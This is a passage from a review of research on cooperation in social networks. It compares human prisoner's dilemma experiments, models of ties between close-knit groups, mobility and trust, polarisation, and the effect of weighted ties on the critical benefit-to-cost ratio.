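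Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, doubt the result for the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the gap in cooperation was already present in the first 20 of the 80 rounds, and groups that start out more cooperative tend to stay that way. The statistical effect of clustering also disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between sessions.

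Suri and Watts ran a public goods game online with 24 players at a time. They tested five networks, ranging from separate groups in which everyone was connected to everyone else to a random network with almost no clustering. Every player had five contacts. Contributions declined over ten rounds in much the same way on all five networks.

To find out why, the researchers secretly replaced four players with computer players who always gave either everything or nothing. People gave more beside a generous computer player and less beside a selfish one. Contacts who knew each other behaved more alike, but they became selfish together as easily as generous. People two steps away from the generous computer players gave no more than usual. People with two of them as direct contacts gave less than people with one, apparently because they were tempted to take advantage.

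*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested whether well-connected people promote cooperation. The researchers placed 625 people on a grid with four contacts each and 604 on a network where people had between two and 16. Cooperation fell from about 60 percent to about 30 percent in both networks. When the researchers reshuffled everyone's contacts in every round, cooperation was low from the start.

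Players could see what their contacts earned, but these earnings did not predict the players' next moves. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their contacts had cooperated too. People who had just defected did not respond this way and, if anything, were less likely to cooperate when many of their contacts had. When *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) modelled this observed behaviour instead of copying, the differences between networks disappeared.

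### The experiment that found an effect

Rand and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had used the wrong payoffs. They placed people on rings where each person had two, four or six contacts, and they set *b*/*c* to 2, 4 or 6. Players saw their contacts' choices and earnings after each round.

In the laboratory, 109 people played 50 rounds with two contacts each and a *b*/*c* ratio of 6. Cooperation held steady when people kept their places on the ring and declined when the researchers reshuffled them every round. Online, 1,163 people played 15 rounds under the nine combinations of payoffs and contacts. Cooperation stabilised in the combinations where *b*/*c* was greater than *k* and kept falling in the others. Clusters of cooperators formed only in the combinations where cooperation stabilised, and defectors in those combinations no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.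 The difference between the two sets of combinations remained after controlling for *b*/*c* itself, though for cooperation in the final round it was only just significant by the usual statistical standard.

| Experiment | Contacts per person | *b*/*c* or its equivalent | Effect of network structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassar | 4 | 4 | Doubtful |
| Suri and Watts | 5 | 2.67 | None |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | 4, or 3.13 on average | 5.67 | None |
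| Rand and colleagues | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | Cooperation lasts if *b*/*c* > *k* |

The rule accounts for the results of Cassar and of Suri and Watts, since neither experiment had a ratio above *k*. Players in both experiments also could not see their contacts' earnings, so they could not copy the highest earners. But in the experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, the ratio was above *k* and players could see their contacts' earnings, and cooperation still fell.

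Rand and colleagues note that this experiment used only one group of players for each network. They also suggest that its high-school players may have experimented more. If people sometimes switch for no apparent reason, clusters break up and cooperation needs a higher *b*/*c*. In Rand and colleagues' own games, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 5.1 percent of the time when *b*/*c* exceeded *k*. At that rate, the model requires a ratio of 4.99 instead of 4 when players have four contacts, so somewhat more experimenting could have pushed the requirement past 5.67. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

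Even where the rule predicts correctly, people may not be copying successful contacts. When *b* is greater than *kc*, a single cooperating contact covers the whole cost of cooperating. Someone willing to cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would therefore behave much as the copying model predicts, without looking at anyone else's earnings. Fixed contacts also give people a reason to return favours, and reshuffling removes that reason. Rand and colleagues reply that cooperation declined in the games with low ratios, even though people kept the same contacts there too. Repeated contact alone is therefore not enough to explain the cooperation, but it may still be necessary.

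The rings in this experiment had no shortcuts, so the results do not show whether long ties would have undermined the stable cooperation. The two kinds of copying model give different predictions for people who swap local ties for long ones but keep the same number of contacts. The rule that *b*/*c* must exceed *k* implies little change, while Masuda and Aihara's simulations imply less cooperation.

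## A few links between separate groups

Each ring or grid in those simulations was a single connected population, so a long tie only shortened a path that already existed. Testing Granovetter's bridge requires a network of dense groups with very few ties between them, like the ten friends with a single tie between Ella and Farid.

In *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018) studied separate groups joined by a few links, using the donation game with averaged payoffs and death-birth updating under weak selection. They found that selection can favour cooperation when a tie connects two groups, even if it would not in either group alone.

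### Why a close-knit group works against cooperation

Suppose Ella's group has no tie to Farid, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1. If Ana is the only cooperator, she averages 1.75 less than her friends. If Ben joins her, the two cooperators average −0.25 and the three defectors 1.5, so the gap is still 1.75. In a group of *n* people who all know each other, a cooperator always earns *c* + *b*/(*n* − 1) less than a defector, so a larger benefit widens the gap.

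In a close-knit group, unlike on a ring, everyone a cooperator helps is also a rival, so no ratio of *b* to *c* is high enough for cooperation to spread.

Fotouhi and colleagues point out that such groups favour spite instead, in which people harm others at a loss to themselves. If Ana gives up 1 in each game to take *d* away from her partner, her average falls by 1 and each friend's average falls by *d*/4. She ends up ahead of them if *d* is more than 4.

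### What one tie changes

A tie between the groups can help cooperation spread, because when Ella's group cooperates and Farid's defects, cooperation crosses the tie slightly more easily than defection. Fotouhi and colleagues found that for two groups of *n* people joined by one tie, the critical ratio is finite and grows roughly as *n*², which agrees with the figure of about 25 for the two groups of five.

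A rough calculation shows why the ratio is so high. Cooperation has to take over each group one person at a time, and at every step cooperators earn *c* + *b*/(*n* − 1) less than defectors. This adds up to about *nc* + *b* over a whole group, and 2*nc* + 2*b* over both. Cooperation regains about 2*b* across the bridge, because the cooperating group's higher earnings count once when Farid reconsiders and again when Ella does. The benefits therefore nearly cancel, and the remainder, which shrinks as the groups grow, has to cover costs that increase with *n*.

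More ties do not help. Suppose Ana also befriends Grace, then Ben befriends Hugo, and so on, with nobody having more than one contact in the other group. The formula that Fotouhi and colleagues used gives these critical ratios:

| Ties between the two groups of five | Critical ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | None is high enough |
| 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 36 |
| 3 | 57 |
| 4 | 123 |
| 5 | None is high enough |

With five ties between the groups, everyone has five contacts in a population of ten. When everyone has the same number of contacts and that number is at least half the population, selection never favours cooperation, because too much of the cooperators' help goes to their rivals. In larger groups the first few extra ties make less difference, but the effect still disappears by the time everyone has one contact in the other group.

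### Brokers and hubs

There are better ways to join two groups than a direct tie. Fotouhi and colleagues also connected them through brokers, who belong to neither group and pass things between them. The table gives the results for large groups, with rounded values for groups of 100.

| Arrangement | Critical ratio | With *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, direct tie | *n*² | 10,000 |
| Two groups, one broker | 2*n*²/5 | 4,000 |
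| Two groups, two brokers in a chain | 4*n* | 400 |
| Three groups around one broker | 3*n* | 300 |
| Ten groups around one broker, or in a ring | 5*n*/4 | 125 |

The second broker probably makes such a difference because the two brokers can support each other. Each has only two contacts, and one is the other broker. If both cooperate while everyone else defects, each averages 0.5 at a ratio of 3, compared with −1 for a lone cooperating broker. Cooperation can therefore start between the brokers, outside the groups that hinder it.

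A ratio of 125 still means that a favour must be worth 125 times its cost. As the number of groups grows, the critical ratio approaches *n*, which is about the number of contacts each person has. Linking many close-knit groups therefore makes cooperation about as easy as the rule that *b*/*c* must exceed *k* implies, but no easier.

Cooperation does far better when the groups are stars, in which everyone is tied only to one central person. Selection never favours cooperation in a single star, but when Fotouhi and colleagues joined the centres of two large stars of equal size, the critical ratio was only 2.5, however many outer people there were. The outer people can copy only the central person, so they adopt whatever that person does, and cooperation does not have to spread through them one by one. If one star has ten times as many outer people as the other, the ratio rises to about 4.5.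 For a ring of many stars it falls to 1.5, below the average of about two contacts per person.

Some groups fall between these extremes, with a small core whose members know everyone and a large periphery whose members know only the core. When two such groups are joined through their cores, the critical ratio is about 4 times the size of one core, minus 1.5. A core of two people requires a ratio of 6.5 and a core of five requires 18.5, no matter how large the periphery is.

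These results suggest that the shape of the groups matters more than the bridge between them. The results also depend on people treating all their contacts alike. A real broker could refuse to deal with one side or demand better terms, and Fotouhi and colleagues note that their model leaves this out.

### Random and real networks

Real groups are less regular than these. Fotouhi and colleagues generated ten random networks of 40 people, each of which either never favoured cooperation or did so only at a very high ratio. They then joined the networks in pairs with a single tie, testing all 1,600 possible placements for each pair. In most cases the typical critical ratio improved substantially, though it improved less when one of the networks strongly favoured spite.

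Another example began with four random networks. Three never favoured cooperation, and the fourth had a critical ratio of 43. When people in different networks were linked with a probability of 1 in 100, the critical ratio of the combined network was 14. But joining two networks that already favoured cooperation sometimes produced a network that favoured it less strongly than either had alone.

The researchers also studied real networks of friendships among fourth-grade and fifth-grade pupils, members of a karate club, and pupils at a high school. A standard algorithm divided each network into two or three communities. In every case the critical ratio was better for the whole network than for any of its communities.

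This shows that the effect does not depend on artificially neat groups. But the result is a calculation based on the structure of real friendship networks. Nobody in them played a donation game, so it is not evidence that ties between communities made anyone more cooperative. The researchers left out the third-grade pupils because most of them were friends with most of the others and the algorithm found no communities. Even above the critical ratio, a single cooperator under weak selection takes over only slightly more often than it would by chance.

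### Swapping ties instead of adding them

In *Spreading of cooperative behaviour across interdependent groups*, Jiang and Perc (2013) also found that a limited number of ties between groups is best for cooperation, although their model differs in almost every detail. Their two groups had between 100 and 10,000 members each. Members of group A had four contacts on average, and members of group B had six. Each member of group B had a certain probability of swapping one tie inside the group for a tie to a random member of group A. Nobody could have more than one tie to the other group.

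Half of the players started as cooperators. All players used Nowak and May's payoffs, added up over all their contacts. A random player then compared its total with that of one random contact. If the contact had earned more, the player copied it with a probability that depended on the difference. The measure of success was the share of cooperators after a long time, whereas Fotouhi and colleagues measured the chance that a single cooperator takes over.

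At a temptation *T* of 1.18 (a *b*/*c* of about 12), cooperation was highest when an intermediate share of group B had a tie to group A. Jiang and Perc explain that cooperation cannot spread between the groups if there are too few ties, and that the two groups behave as one if there are too many. The gain was largest when both groups had a regular layout, with ties only to near neighbours. Even then, it appeared only when *T* was above about 1.15. At lower values, ties between the groups mostly reduced cooperation. When some members of group A had very many contacts, cooperation was already high and ties between the groups had little effect.

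The peak in cooperation came mainly from group B, which had lost some of its internal ties. In group A, which only gained ties, cooperation rose steadily or stayed the same. Jiang and Perc conclude that removing ties within group B generally had a stronger effect than adding ties to group A. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from group B having fewer internal ties, and would have appeared without any links between the groups. To test this, researchers would have to remove the same ties from group B without replacing them.

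Jiang and Perc also found that ties between the groups were more likely than other ties to connect two cooperators, and that players with such ties cooperated more. They compare this with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, among whom ties are more common between people who cooperate. The resemblance is loose, because the Hadza can choose their contacts and the simulated players could not.

Other simulations gave similar results. *Optimal interdependence between networks for the evolution of cooperation* (2013) reports that an intermediate density of links between networks best promotes cooperation under several update rules, provided that the links are strong enough. Tang, Wang and Li (2014), in *Moderate Intra-Group Bias Maximizes Cooperation on Interdependent Populations*, found that cooperation was highest when people moderately favoured their own group.

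### Learning whom to trust

In all these models, people must play with every contact, including those who exploit them. Outside a simulation, someone who doubts a stranger can usually walk away. *The Evolution of Trust and Cooperation Between Strangers* (Macy and Skvoretz, 1998) added this option to a prisoner's dilemma that two people play only once.

Refusing to play protects cooperators only if they can tell whom to refuse. The simulated players could judge a stranger by their own intentions or by outward signs of the stranger's intentions. In *Social Order in Artificial Worlds* (1998), Macy explains that these signs had no fixed meaning at the start. Cooperation depended on players in the same area coming to agree on what the signs meant.

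Macy and Skvoretz found that reliable rules for trusting strangers developed first among neighbours and then spread to outsiders through weak ties. The result depended on how much a player got for refusing to play and on how much of the interaction took place among neighbours. The rules that spread were ways of recognising cooperators, which are closer to information than to the sacrifice a player makes in a donation game. "Weak ties" in this model are contacts with outsiders, so the finding is about whether ties reach outside the group, not how close people feel.

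### Too little and too much movement

People can also connect groups by moving between them. In 2002 Macy and Yoshimichi Sato used this idea to explain why, in surveys and laboratory studies, Americans are more likely than Japanese people to trust strangers, even though Japan is supposed to have the more collectivist culture. They suggested that Americans move more often and so get more practice at judging newcomers.

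The simulation had 1,000 people in neighbourhoods of 10 to 100. In each round, a person looked for a partner either in the neighbourhood or in an open market, where having more potential partners made a good match more likely. *A Replication That Failed* (Will and Hegselmann, 2008) gives the payoffs. With the largest possible market, two cooperators earned 0.7 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator earned 1 and the cooperator lost 0.5. If both defected or either refused to play, each lost 0.2. At these payoffs, a cooperator should accept a stranger who has more than a 25 percent chance of cooperating, so even a moderate ability to judge strangers is valuable.

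People learned from their own results and by imitating successful neighbours. When few people moved, they rarely met strangers and trusted only their neighbours. With moderate movement, they learned to read signs of character and could use the market. When nearly everyone moved, neighbourhoods were hardly different from the market. People could no longer build trust locally, and so few were trustworthy that reading the signs was not worthwhile.

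Will and Hegselmann rebuilt the model from its published description. They confirmed that moderate movement increased trust, but in their version trust did not collapse when everyone moved. In *Reply to Will and Hegselmann* (2008), Macy and Sato answered that the collapse had occurred only at the upper limit of movement, and that their explanation of the difference between the two countries was stronger without it. They described their simulations as "existence proofs" of what could happen under certain conditions. In *Remark on a Reply* (2008), Will and Hegselmann objected that the harm from too much movement had been the central claim.

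Will later traced the disagreement to a delay in the original program, where newcomers did not adjust their willingness to use the market until they had stayed in a neighbourhood for a full round. When he removed this delay, movement had no effect on trust. Macy and Sato then halved the speed at which people learned in Will's version, and both effects returned. Trust in strangers nearly doubled as the share of people moving rose from 0 to 0.2, then fell. In the original model, the fall began only at 0.9.

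Macy and Sato consider the new turning point more realistic because observed mobility rates in rich countries are below 0.3. But a round in the model does not correspond to any real period of time, so this comparison is weak evidence. The mechanism remains plausible, but its results change or vanish with small changes to how people learn, and the exchange does not establish how much mobility is too much.

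### Rewarding people who help everyone

In *The evolution of universal cooperation*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2023) tested how contact between groups affects cooperation among real people. They distinguished between contributing to a club good, which benefits only the contributor's own group, and contributing to a public good, which benefits everyone. Boston's West Enders faced this kind of choice, since their friends and a neighbourhood-wide campaign both needed their time.

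In the experiment, two groups of four played 20 rounds. In each round a player could keep one unit or put it into one of the two goods.

| Use of one unit | Returned to the player | To each other group member | To each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Club good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Public good | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 3 |

The public good produces the most in total, but the contributor and their group get more from the club good, and each player earns the most by keeping the unit. To give people a reason to contribute, Gross and colleagues added a second stage, in which each player met one other person and could pay 1 to give that person 3. Players could reward contributors and refuse to help people who had kept their unit. In some sessions they met only members of their own group, while in others they were equally likely to meet anyone.

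The estimated probability of contributing to the public good was 52 percent when people met only their own group and 73 percent when they met people from both groups. The probability of contributing to the club good fell from 37 to 20 percent. Free-riding did not change, so contact between groups altered whom people cooperated with more than how many people cooperated.

Whom players helped in the second stage explains the shift. Within closed groups, players were equally likely to help contributors to either good. When they met people from both groups, they helped contributors to the public good more often. This makes sense, since an outsider has received nothing from a club-good contributor.

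Gross and colleagues also simulated populations of people who rewarded only those who contributed to the same good as they did. If help gives the recipient 3 and takes 1 from the helper, two such cooperators each gain 2 by helping one another, so contributing leaves a person better off once more than half of the people they could meet are cooperators of their kind. With closed groups, most people ended up supporting only the club good. With open groups, most supported the public good if help was valuable enough. When help was worth only 2.5, free-riders took over if groups were open, whereas closed groups could still maintain their club goods. Dividing a population into many small groups also made the public good harder to establish.

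The experiment supports frequent contact between groups, while the calculations of Fotouhi and colleagues support very few ties. The results probably differ because players in the experiment can withhold help from anyone who doesn't deserve it, and more contacts outside the group give them more people who can reward them for contributing. In the donation game on a network, cooperators help unconditionally, so more outside contacts mean more people to help. The experiment also had no lasting ties between individuals, so it did not test whether one bridge would be enough.

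### When contact drives groups apart

In most of these models, people either copy someone from another group or ignore them. Andreas Flache and Michael Macy asked what happens if people can also come to dislike those who differ from them. Their model concerns opinions and doesn't include a cooperation game.

Flache and Macy simulated 100 people in 20 separate groups of five, with random opinions on two issues. In one version, people moved towards the opinions of their contacts, and more strongly towards those they already resembled. In the other, people also moved away from contacts whose opinions were very different. They then added about 29 random ties between the groups. They measured polarisation on a scale that is close to 0 when everyone agrees and close to 1 when two equal camps disagree about everything.

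| Version | Polarisation in separate groups | With ties between groups |
|---|---|---|
| People only move closer | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| People can also move apart | 0.23 | 0.5 |

When people's opinions could only move closer, the ties brought the groups together, as Granovetter's theory implies, but when opinions could also move apart, the ties more than doubled polarisation. Most separate groups settled on a moderate view, but some split into two hostile extremes. When a tie linked an extremist in a split group to someone in a moderate group, the moderate moved towards the extremist's view or towards the opposite extreme, and then influenced their friends. The moderate had little influence on the extremist, because the extremist was still reacting against opponents in their own group.

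In a second experiment, the groups formed a ring, with one tie between each pair of neighbouring groups. Adding 20 ties between neighbouring groups did not noticeably change polarisation. Adding 20 ties between random people raised it from about 0.4 to about 0.55, so the effect depended on how far the new ties reached as well as how many there were.

The effect depends on people starting out more likely to attract than to repel each other, which lets nearby people become alike while distant ones stay different. When Flache and Macy made attraction and repulsion equally likely at the start, long ties no longer polarised people more than short ones did. With ten issues instead of two, hardly any pair disagreed on enough of them to become hostile, so polarisation almost disappeared with or without the added long ties.

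## Cooperation when some ties are stronger than others

In most of the models so far, long ties had the same weight as other ties. If some ties have more weight than others, the critical ratio can fall almost to 1, the point at which any favour can spread if the recipient gains more than the giver loses. Whether the ratio falls that far depends on who has the strong ties and on what a tie's weight affects in the model.

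A tie's weight can set how often two people play each other, how often one copies the other, or both. In Allen and colleagues' model, it sets both, so someone who plays mostly with one friend also mostly copies that friend.

### Tracing behaviour back to its source

Allen and colleagues calculate the critical ratio by tracing where people's behaviour came from. Suppose Ella copied her behaviour from Ana, who had copied it from Ben. As we go back in time, the source moves from person to person in a random walk that is more likely to follow a heavy tie than a light one. Farid's behaviour can be traced back in the same way, and eventually the two walks meet at someone from whom both behaviours came. The average time until the walks meet is Ella and Farid's meeting time. If payoffs don't influence copying, the meeting time equals the time the two can expect to spend behaving differently after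 a new behaviour appears.

Let *t*₁ be the average meeting time for two people who are one random step apart, and *t*₂ and *t*₃ the averages for two and three steps. (A walk can double back, so the person two steps from Ana may be Ana herself, with a meeting time of zero.) Under death-birth updating and weak selection, cooperation has the advantage if

*b*/*c* > *t*₂ / (*t*₃ − *t*₁)

The condition compares a cooperator with its rivals, who are two steps away. The cooperator always pays the cost *c*, but a rival pays it only while also cooperating, so the cooperator's extra cost grows with *t*₂, the time that the two behave differently. The cooperator also gets more help than a rival does. Its contacts are one step away from it and the rival's contacts are three steps away, so its own contacts spend more time cooperating alongside it. This advantage grows with *t*₃ − *t*₁.

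The condition also explains why selection never favours cooperation in a star. A random walk on a star alternates between the centre and the outer people, so three steps lead to the same places as one and *t*₃ equals *t*₁.

### One close friend among ten contacts

The meeting times are simple if every position in the network looks alike, with everyone dividing their time in the same proportions. In a population of *N*, *t*₁ is then *N* − 1 and *t*₂ is *N* − 2. If everyone has *k* equal ties, *t*₃ is *N* + *N*/*k* − 3, as *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) sets out. For unequal ties, *N*/*k* becomes *NS*, where *S* is the sum of the squares of a person's contact shares. The critical ratio is therefore

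(*N* − 2) / (*NS* − 2)

*S* is the probability that Ana picks the same contact both times if she picks twice at random, with each contact's chance proportional to the time she spends with them. The table gives the results for 100 people with ten contacts each.

| How each person divides their time | *S* | 1/*S* | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ties with 10% each | 0.100 | 10.0 | 12.25 |
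| Five ties with 19% each, five with 1% | 0.181 | 5.5 | 6.09 |
| One tie with 50%, nine with about 5.6% | 0.278 | 3.6 | 3.80 |
| Two ties with 46% each, eight with 1% | 0.424 | 2.4 | 2.43 |
| One tie with 91%, nine with 1% | 0.829 | 1.2 | 1.21 |

We can read 1/*S* as an effective number of contacts. Ella spends 60 percent of her time with one friend and 10 percent with each of four others, so she has five contacts but an effective number of 2.5.

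In their later paper on isothermal graphs, Allen and colleagues reached the same formula for a wider class of networks, in which everyone spends the same total time with contacts but may divide it differently among them. They replace 1/*S* with the harmonic average of everyone's effective number of contacts, which is influenced most by the people with the lowest numbers. Suppose very weak ties join a large ring to an equally large group in which everyone knows everyone. The average effective number is close to 4, even though half the population has an enormous number of contacts.

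Suppose *b* = 3, *c* = 1, and Ana and Ben each give the other 91 percent of their time. If both cooperate, each earns at least 0.91 × 3 − 1 = 1.73, even if all their other contacts defect. If both defect, each earns at most 0.27, even if all their other contacts cooperate. Two friends this close therefore always do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With ten equal ties, Ana and Ben would each earn −0.7 if they cooperated and all their other contacts defected.

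A lone cooperator still starts at a disadvantage. If only Ana cooperates, she earns −1 and Ben earns 2.73. But the two nearly always copy each other, so they soon behave alike and are almost as likely to end up cooperating as defecting. Cooperation can spread beyond the pair only through the nine weak ties.

The strong tie has to be mutual, and it has to affect both playing and copying. Allen and colleagues also derived a condition for models with separate weights for each. When every position looks alike, we can calculate *S* for such a model by multiplying each contact's share of games by the same contact's share of copying, then adding up the results. For the same 100 people, this gives:

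| Whom people play | Whom people copy | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All ten contacts equally | All ten contacts equally | 12.25 |
| One friend 91% of the time | All ten contacts equally | 12.25 |
| All ten contacts equally | One friend 91% of the time | 12.25 |
| One friend 91% of the time | The same friend 91% of the time | 1.21 |
| One friend 91% of the time | A different friend 91% of the time | None is high enough |

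If Ana gives most of her help to Ben but Ben is equally likely to copy any of his contacts, he is no more likely than her other contacts to copy her cooperation. Most of her help may well go to a defector.

### Close-knit groups and weak contact between them

Close partnerships can favour cooperation even in a group where everyone knows everyone, although equal ties never do in such a group. In a group of 100, each person's tie to their partner must be more than 12 times as heavy as each of their other ties, which means spending more than about 11 percent of their time with their partner. If partners spend half their time together, the critical ratio is 4.2.

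The formula also applies to two groups of five friends in which everyone has a weak tie to everyone in the other group. If each of these ties has 1 percent of the weight of a friendship, the critical ratio is about 18. At 5 percent, it rises to 36. No ratio is high enough at 10 percent or if the groups have no contact at all, so contact helps in this case only if it is weak.

Allen and colleagues found that weights had a similar effect in networks recording which Grevy's zebras and which Asiatic wild asses spend time together. When the team counted every pair ever seen together as an equal tie, the networks were so dense that they behaved like groups in which everyone knows everyone. When they gave almost all the weight to pairs seen together more often than chance would predict, the same networks could favour cooperation. These results were calculated from the networks, and the animals did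 not play a donation game. But they show that recording only whether a tie exists can give the wrong answer about whether a network favours cooperation.

A low critical ratio does not mean that cooperation usually wins. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) points out that the ratio alone is not enough to compare networks. Suppose each person's score is 1 plus a thousandth of their average payoff, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. Among the 100 people with one close friend each, a lone cooperator takes over about 1.07 percent of the time, compared with 0.96 percent if all ties are equal and 1 percent if payoffs have no effect.

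### Strengthening ties between people with few contacts

In real networks, some people have far more contacts than others, and not everyone can have a partner who puts them first. Wang and colleagues looked for a pattern of weights that would help cooperation in such networks. They made each tie's weight inversely proportional to the product of the two people's numbers of contacts.

Suppose Ana has two contacts: Ben, who also has two, and Grace, who has 20. Ana's tie to Ben gets a weight of 1/4 and her tie to Grace gets 1/40, so she spends 91 percent of her time with Ben. With equal weights, Ana would spend half her time with Grace, but Grace would spend only a twentieth of hers with Ana. This weighting therefore shifts time from one-sided relationships to mutual ones.

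With equal ties and an average of four contacts, networks in which people had more unequal numbers of contacts needed a higher *b*/*c*. The new weights reversed this, and the most unequal networks favoured cooperation more than networks in which everyone had the same number. (Where everyone has the same number of contacts, the pattern leaves all ties equal and changes nothing.)

Wang and colleagues then tested nearly 30,000 random networks of 100 people. Weighting the ties raised the share that could favour cooperation at some ratio from 79 to 87 percent. In the public goods game, the share that could favour cooperation while cooperating was still a sacrifice for the individual rose from 42 to 76 percent. The weights also lowered the requirement for cooperation in all 13 real networks tested, which included friendships, e-mails and scientific collaborations. For a karate club with 34 members,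 the critical ratio fell from 7.35 to 3.68, which is below the average of about 4.5 contacts per member.

Most of these figures come from an approximation, which usually agreed with the exact formula to within about 5 percent but was less reliable for very small networks. In simulations of the karate club, pairs of cooperators formed most often between members with few contacts and rarely between well-connected ones. The new weights strengthened this pattern.

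### Lopsided ties under birth-death updating

All these results assume death-birth updating. Under birth-death updating, cooperators compete with the people they help. Allen and colleagues proved that cooperation never has the advantage under this rule if everyone has the same total tie weight, however unevenly each person divides it among their ties. They left open what happens when the totals differ.

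Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, showed that cooperation can then win. Take six people in a line, with these tie weights between neighbours:

| Tie | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight** | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

Person 3 has a total weight of 101, so when person 3 is picked, their behaviour goes to person 2 about 99 percent of the time. Person 2 has a total weight of 10,100, so when person 2 is picked, their behaviour goes to person 3 only about 1 percent of the time and otherwise to person 1. Person 3 can therefore help person 2 with little risk of having their own behaviour replaced. Persons 1 and 2 soon adopt person 3's behaviour, and persons 5 and 6 likewise adopt person 4's.

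If the first three people cooperate and the others defect, the cooperators earn about *b* − *c* each and the defectors earn almost nothing. The cooperators are picked more often, and about 1 percent of the time person 4 adopts person 3's behaviour, and person 4's two followers then adopt it too. The line behaves like a contest between two groups of three, which the cooperators are more likely to win as long as *b* is greater than *c*.

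A lone cooperator that starts at position 3 or 4 almost always wins over its two followers first, but one that starts at any of the other four positions almost always disappears. Even so, the critical ratio approaches 1 as the differences between the weights grow. Chowdhury proved that the critical ratio can also approach 1 in any network of at least six people in which some path visits everyone once. In a line of five, it is always above 7.

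Under Birth-death updating, then, a different kind of strong tie helps cooperation. The tie between persons 2 and 3 takes up nearly all of person 3's contact but hardly any of person 2's, whereas Allen and colleagues' close friends are each other's strongest tie. The result also requires enormous differences in weight, which make crossings between the two groups rare and the contest very slow. It shows that Birth-death updating does not by itself rule out cooperation, but there is no evidence that people's friendships have this pattern.

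### Giving more to close friends

Other researchers have applied the distinction between strong and weak ties to the prisoner's dilemma, including Xu, Liu and You (2011), in *Importance of tie strengths in the prisonerʼs dilemma game on social networks*, and Han and Li, in *How the weak and strong links affect the evolution of prisoner’s dilemma*. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Relational Diversity Promotes Cooperation in Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, cited Granovetter and argued that people do not treat all their friends alike.

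They simulated the game on two Facebook networks, with 769 and 6,596 users. In each round, a cooperator with *k* friends had a budget of *kc* and could split it equally or give more to closer friends, up to giving everything to the closest one. Half the users started as cooperators. With *b* = 20 and *c* = 1, cooperation died out when cooperators split their budgets equally. Cooperation increased as they favoured close friends more, until everyone cooperated.

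Suppose two cooperators have 20 friends each and are each other's closest friend. If they split their budgets equally and everyone else defects, each gives up 20 and gets 20 from the other, netting zero, while a defector who is friends with both gets 40. If they give everything to each other, each gives up 20 and gets 400, and the defectors get nothing. Their friends then copy them. In one run, Xu and colleagues started with just two such pairs of cooperators in the smaller network, and cooperation spread to everyone. About a third of the users in each network belonged to a pair of mutual best friends.

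The effect does not require people to copy close friends more often, since players compared themselves with a random friend regardless of tie strength. With random comparison, the weak-selection formula for networks where every position looks alike gives no benefit from unequal giving. But selection in these simulations was so strong that a player almost always copied a friend with a higher total, and two cooperators who earn 380 each can convert everyone around them to cooperation.

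Xu and colleagues measured the strength of a tie by the share of friends that two people had in common. The simulations therefore show that concentrating giving on ties within a circle helps, but they cannot separate the effect of closeness from the effect of shared friends.

Two later papers extended the idea. Xu and Yue (2016), in *The emergence of cooperation in tie strength models*, found that favouring strong ties still promoted cooperation when some players were extortioners. Xu and Wang (2015), in *The Emergence of Relationship-based Cooperation*, had four types of player compete: those who gave mainly to close friends, mainly to strangers, to everyone alike, or to no one. The players who favoured close friends did best if players of the same type had stronger ties with each other. That assumption largely explains the result, because it directs their help towards others who will return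 it.

### Simulations in which weights hardly matter

Buesser, Peña and colleagues (2011), in *The influence of tie strength on evolutionary games on networks*, found much smaller effects. Their main simulations had 2,000 players with an average of eight contacts each, and half the players started as cooperators. The researchers multiplied the payoff from each game by the weight of the tie, then added up each player's weighted payoffs. They tested two rules for copying. Under one, players copied the contact with the highest total if it was higher than their own. Under the other, players picked a contact with probability proportional to tie weight and might copy that contact if it had earned more.

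When Buesser and colleagues assigned weights to ties at random, cooperation was almost the same as with equal ties, whether everyone had the same number of contacts or a few people had very many. Random weights do little to create close partnerships. If a person's eight ties have weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, the effective number of contacts is still about six.

They also used a real network of 738 physicists who study economics, in which a tie's weight was the number of papers two people had written together. A second version gave less weight to papers with many authors, who may hardly know one another. The table gives the average share of cooperators across the prisoner's dilemma payoffs they tried.

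| Tie weights | Copying the best-paid contact | Comparing with one contact |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 22.1% | 15.7% |
| Number of joint papers | 16.4% | 14.7% |
| Joint papers, adjusted for number of authors | 20.3% | 17.1% |

Weights reduced cooperation in three of the four comparisons and raised it slightly in the fourth. Because they had only one real network, the researchers drew no general conclusion about whether strong ties help or hinder cooperation. They did conclude that the pattern of ties mattered more than the weights.

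Buesser and colleagues' results for well-connected people conflict more directly with those of Wang and colleagues. Buesser and colleagues made each tie's weight depend on the product of the two people's numbers of contacts. Averaged over all the payoffs they tried, cooperation was highest when weight rose moderately with the product. It was lower when weight fell as the product rose, the pattern Wang and colleagues recommend.

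The most likely reason is that the two groups calculated payoffs differently. Buesser and colleagues added them up, which favours well-connected cooperators with strong ties. Wang and colleagues averaged them, which removes this advantage and leaves well-connected people with many one-sided relationships. Buesser and colleagues also report that studies of phone calls and scientific collaboration found no relationship between a tie's weight and this product, so neither pattern describes those networks.

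| Study | Strongest ties | What weight affects | Payoffs | Selection | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | Between mutual partners | Playing and copying | Averaged | Weak | Critical ratio approaches 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Between people with few contacts | Playing and copying | Averaged | Weak | Critical ratio falls |
| Chowdhury | Strong for one person, weak for the other | Playing and copying | Averaged | Weak, birth-death | Cooperation becomes possible |
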